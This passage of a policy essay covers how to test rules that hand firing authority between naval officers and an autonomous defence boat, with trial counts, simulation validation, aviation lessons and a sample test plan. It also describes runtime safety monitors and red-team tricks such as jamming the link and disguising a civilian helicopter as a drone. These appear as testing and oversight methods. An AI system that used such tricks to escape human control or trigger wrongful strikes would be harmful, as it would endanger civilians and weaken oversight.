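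Some of these measures already appear in Department of Defense guidance. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells operational testers to evaluate response times and users' ability to recognize and react to unexpected behaviour, but sets no pass marks for them. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds clarity about roles and testable handoff protocols. Paul and colleagues suggest recording transition warnings in future STAR-SKY flights.

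However, a lot of command software falls outside both Pentagon documents, including planning tools built on language models. The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, and the guidebook leaves out decision aids that don't physically act.

### From paper to the fleet

The cheapest check is an expert analysis that needs no computer. Analysts consider how each command could cause harm if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The Department of Defense describes a team that analysed an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network this way, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight test. The team found that some handoff procedures between human and machine were ambiguous, and that the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe might itself be unsafe. In all, it found 50 more safety-critical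 issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The results depend heavily on the experts who take part, and the method doesn't produce a failure rate.

Simulation can then show where a rule fails. In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021), a simulated drone had to avoid other aircraft while its pilot's commands arrived late. The drone waited for the command and then chose a manoeuvre close to it. It chose the same type of manoeuvre as the pilot 84 percent of the time, but waiting could bring the aircraft closer together and make the manoeuvre more aggressive. A tester can lengthen the delay in such a simulation until the rule fails, which nobody would do with real aircraft. But no number of runs can reveal a problem that the programmers left out of the model, such as a pilot who misreads the display.

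Validating a framework requires studies with human participants. *HIFuzz* (2023) moved from automated simulation to tests with human operators for small drones, but it tested only the remote pilot and left the mission commander and safety officer for later. The commander matters most in a study of command authority. With a simulator, researchers can give every crew the same attack, insert errors, and start the session after the crew has been awake for 20 hours, but they can't make an officer believe that 200 people will die.

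Live exercises add bad weather, faulty equipment and real radios, but they produce few transfers, perhaps 30 in a week. They are therefore mainly useful for checking whether crews behave at sea as they did in the simulator. To keep such tests safe, the Department of Defense recommends a separate monitoring program that can switch the vehicle to a safe mode. This allows bolder tests, but the monitor applies its own rule for transferring control. Testers should count each of its interventions as a failure of the rule they are testing, or the system will look safer than it would be without the monitor.

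Researchers can use logs to continue the study after fielding. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and regularly running it on a sample of live inputs. If the two systems' outputs start to differ, the fielded one has drifted. They also want records of who granted authority to whom and why operators rejected recommendations. But logs can't show what would have happened under another rule, and a wrongful strike will appear in them as a success until somebody discovers it was wrongful.

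### How many trials?

If a rule fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works for more than about 30 trials. A test that allows one or two failures needs more trials to establish the same limit.

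| Failures allowed | Trials to support a rate below 1% | Trials to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Comparing two rules takes many trials as well. Suppose a fixed allocation succeeds in 90 percent of attacks and a switching rule in 95 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

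n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 430

trials. If the fixed allocation succeeded only 80 percent of the time, about 72 per group would be enough.

These figures assume independent trials, but repeated trials by the same crew are not independent. A crew that misunderstands the display will probably misunderstand it every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per crew and ρ is the correlation between trials by the same crew. With a modest ρ of 0.1, 300 trials by 15 crews (20 each) are equivalent to about 103 independent trials. If none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is around 3 percent instead of 1 percent. If a single crew did all 300, they would be equivalent to only about ten, so testing another crew usually provides more information than testing the same crew for another day.

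### Who validates the simulation?

A simulation can replace some live trials only if its predictions match live results. DOT&E expects a validation plan to state the range of conditions, the live and simulated data to be compared, the statistical risk and the method. The Department of Defense adds that testers should compare the spread of results as well as the average. The spread is important for takeovers. Suppose crews take over in 10 seconds on average both in the simulator and at sea, but one crew in 20 takes more than 25 seconds at sea and none does in the simulator. The simulator then misses the slow takeovers, which are the most likely to sink the ship.

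"Validated" can also mean much less than this. In the subtitle of *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) describes the work as an "empirically-validated framework". The model simulates teams of people and robots, with each person's trust rising or falling as the robots succeed or fail. Kalluri checked the simulation against a published meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, and ran no new trials with people. The check covered how strongly trust correlates with eight factors.

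Four of the eight simulated correlations fell inside the meta-analysis's confidence intervals. The closest match was for robot reliability (0.59 in the simulation, 0.60 in the meta-analysis), while the simulated effect of a person's experience with robots was much too weak (0.06 against 0.22). Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to set how fast trust grows in the model, so the matches are not a fully independent test.

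The model did worse on how trust changes over time. Kalluri set the rate of trust loss so that losses would be 1.3 to 1.7 times gains, in line with a published benchmark of 1.5, but the ratio averaged 0.31 in the runs. Kalluri interprets this as a finding about teams in which failures are rare or trust is easily repaired. It could equally mean that the model is wrong, and only data from real teams could show which explanation is correct.

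In one of the model's five scenarios, the robots were 40 percent reliable and only a third of tasks succeeded, yet trust rose from 70 to 73 out of 100, the highest final score of the five. A navy that used the model to predict when officers would stop relying on a faulty machine could be badly misled. The model may still be useful for generating ideas to test. To validate it for authority transfer, researchers would have to publish its predictions for a set of crews before those crews entered the simulator.

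### Lessons from airliners and driverless cars

Civil aviation already has a rule that moves a decision from a person to a machine within seconds. When two airliners get too close, their collision-avoidance systems tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the system's instruction to climb. About 100 people were hurt. Conflicting instructions from a controller and the system also contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 that killed 71 people. International rules then made it clearer that pilots must follow the system.

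The first incident had exposed the ambiguity 17 months before the second, so collecting reports isn't enough unless somebody has the job of changing the rule. People also have to be willing to report. In the U.S., NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A navy needs something similar for officers who lose track of who controls a launcher. After the accidental Patriot launch in Iraq, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which is unlikely to encourage other tactical directors to report near misses.

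Civil aviation has not solved how to guide all the aircraft approaching an airport when one of them has lost its control link, according to *UAS in the Airspace* (2022), a review of drones in civil airspace.

Developers of automated cars face the 3/n problem on a much larger scale. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that cars must drive about 844 million miles without a failure to support a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles with a safety factor of two. A hundred cars averaging 30 miles an hour around the clock would need 32 years to cover that distance. Developers therefore combine road miles with simulated ones and test under declared operating conditions, such as certain speeds and types of road.

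California has also collected reports of self-driving car "disengagements", in which a test driver takes over or the software stops driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites an analysis that inferred from a fall in disengagements that the cars were becoming more reliable. They probably were, but drivers also take over less often when they pay less attention or the roads are easier. A navy that counted takeovers without deliberately introducing errors would have the same difficulty telling these causes apart.

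Failure rates are less reassuring when an enemy can influence the conditions. Richard and colleagues note that weather, road types and speeds are fairly easy to specify in advance, while the conditions of a contested battle are not. Suppose a rule fails in one condition out of 1,000. That condition would come up in traffic about once in 1,000 trips, but an enemy who discovers it in war can create it every day. A failure rate from randomly chosen attacks therefore measures only how often the rule fails by chance. Testing the rule against an opponent takes a red team, a group that plays the enemy, knows the rule, and has time to look for ways to exploit it.

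### A plan for one rule

Suppose an uncrewed boat defends a tanker against attack drones. An officer on another ship approves each shot while the communications link between them works. Under the rule being tested, the boat decides whether to fire if the link drops. The values in the table are invented, and a navy would have to choose its own.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Delegation | After 5 seconds without a valid signal, the boat may fire at anything it classifies as an attack drone heading for the tanker, except near the civil air route |
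| Return | The officer regains authority once the signal has been steady for 20 seconds and the officer accepts |
| Comparisons | A boat that holds fire whenever the link is down, and a boat that always decides for itself |
| Pass marks | More successful attacks than under either comparison; no more than one wrongful shot in 4,750 simulated outages; an informed decision within 30 seconds of the signal becoming steady in 95% of returns; the officer right about who has authority in 90% of spot checks |
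| Stopping rule | Stop at the second wrongful shot in simulation, or at any unsafe event in a live exercise |
| Retesting | After a change to the classifier, the link or crew training; after a new enemy tactic; after any wrongful shot in service; and otherwise every 12 months |

An attack counts as a success if no attack drone reaches the tanker and the boat hits no civilian aircraft. The attacks must include periods with and without a link. Once an outage has lasted five seconds, a boat using the switching rule behaves exactly like the boat that always decides for itself, provided both have the same ban on firing near the civil air route. The two can differ only in those first five seconds and while the link is up or coming back. The boat using the switching rule and the boat that holds fire differ only during and just after an outage.

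Thirty-six crews could each face 12 attacks under each of the three arrangements, which gives 432 attacks per arrangement. Six crews would follow each of the six possible orders, so practice wouldn't favour one arrangement, as it could have in the STAR-SKY study. At 15 minutes per attack, each crew would need nine hours. Comparing each crew's results across the three arrangements would remove most of the effect of differences in skill between crews. If crews differ greatly in how much the rule helps them, the navy will need more than 36 crews.

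Wrongful shots during an outage are easier to study because the boat acts alone, so testers can run its actual software through thousands of different simulated attacks without a crew. To show that the true failure rate is below 0.1 percent, they could require 3,000 runs without a wrongful shot, but a rule with a true rate of only 0.02 percent would fail that test 45 percent of the time. Allowing one failure in 4,750 runs would support the same claim and reject this rule only about 25 percent of the time.

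The navy has to choose between these tests beforehand. If it runs 3,000 trials, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 4,750, the chance of passing a rule with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent. If the developers fix the software after a failure, the navy has to restart the count with new attacks, because the repaired version will pass the attack that exposed the fault. The Department of Defense already requires independent test data that developers never see, which would prevent them from tuning the boat to the test.

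A live exercise with 30 outages would follow, to check the simulator. It would use real jammers, and the launcher would be unloaded so that a crewed aircraft could safely play the airliner. Even 30 outages without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. If officers take noticeably longer to regain control at sea than in the simulator, the navy should correct the simulator and repeat the crew study.

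The red team would then get two weeks to try to defeat the rule. It might jam the link to put the boat in charge, then send a decoy that makes a civilian helicopter look like an attack drone. If any trick works repeatedly, the rule should fail the test, even if it performs well on average. The navy could then narrow the rule, for example by requiring two kinds of sensor to agree before the boat fires, and test it again.

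The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, and a plan like this would quantify that confidence. The result would apply only to this boat, this rule and similar attacks. Richard and colleagues recommend that test evidence have defined expiry conditions and an assigned owner. They also point to schemes that approve a limited range of changes in advance, so the navy wouldn't need a full retest for every small update.

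### Consent, secrecy and outside review

Soldiers and sailors can't easily refuse when a superior asks for volunteers, so somebody outside the chain of command should recruit them. Individual scores should stay out of their personnel files. Seeded errors involve deception, so an ethics board should approve them and researchers should explain them to participants afterwards. Keeping crews awake for 20 hours needs medical supervision.

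Experiments in combat are harder to justify. Randomly denying some ships a defence that probably works would be wrong. Where nobody knows which arrangement is safer, assigning arrangements at random may be no worse than letting each captain guess, but the study would have to stop if losses reached a set limit. A safer first step is to run the software in the background while people make every decision, and log what it would have done. The log would show how often the software would have been wrong, but it would provide no evidence about takeovers, because people never gave up control.

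The navy could keep the five-second trigger and the boat's weaknesses secret and still publish the number of crews, the measures, the comparisons and whether the rule passed. It could give a sealed copy of the plan to a cleared auditor, such as the GAO in the U.S., before the first trial to show that it hadn't changed the pass marks afterwards. The Department of Defense also recommends government-owned simulations, so that evaluations don't depend on the developer's. Reviewers should be able to rerun a sample of the attacks and see the failed runs as well as the clean ones.
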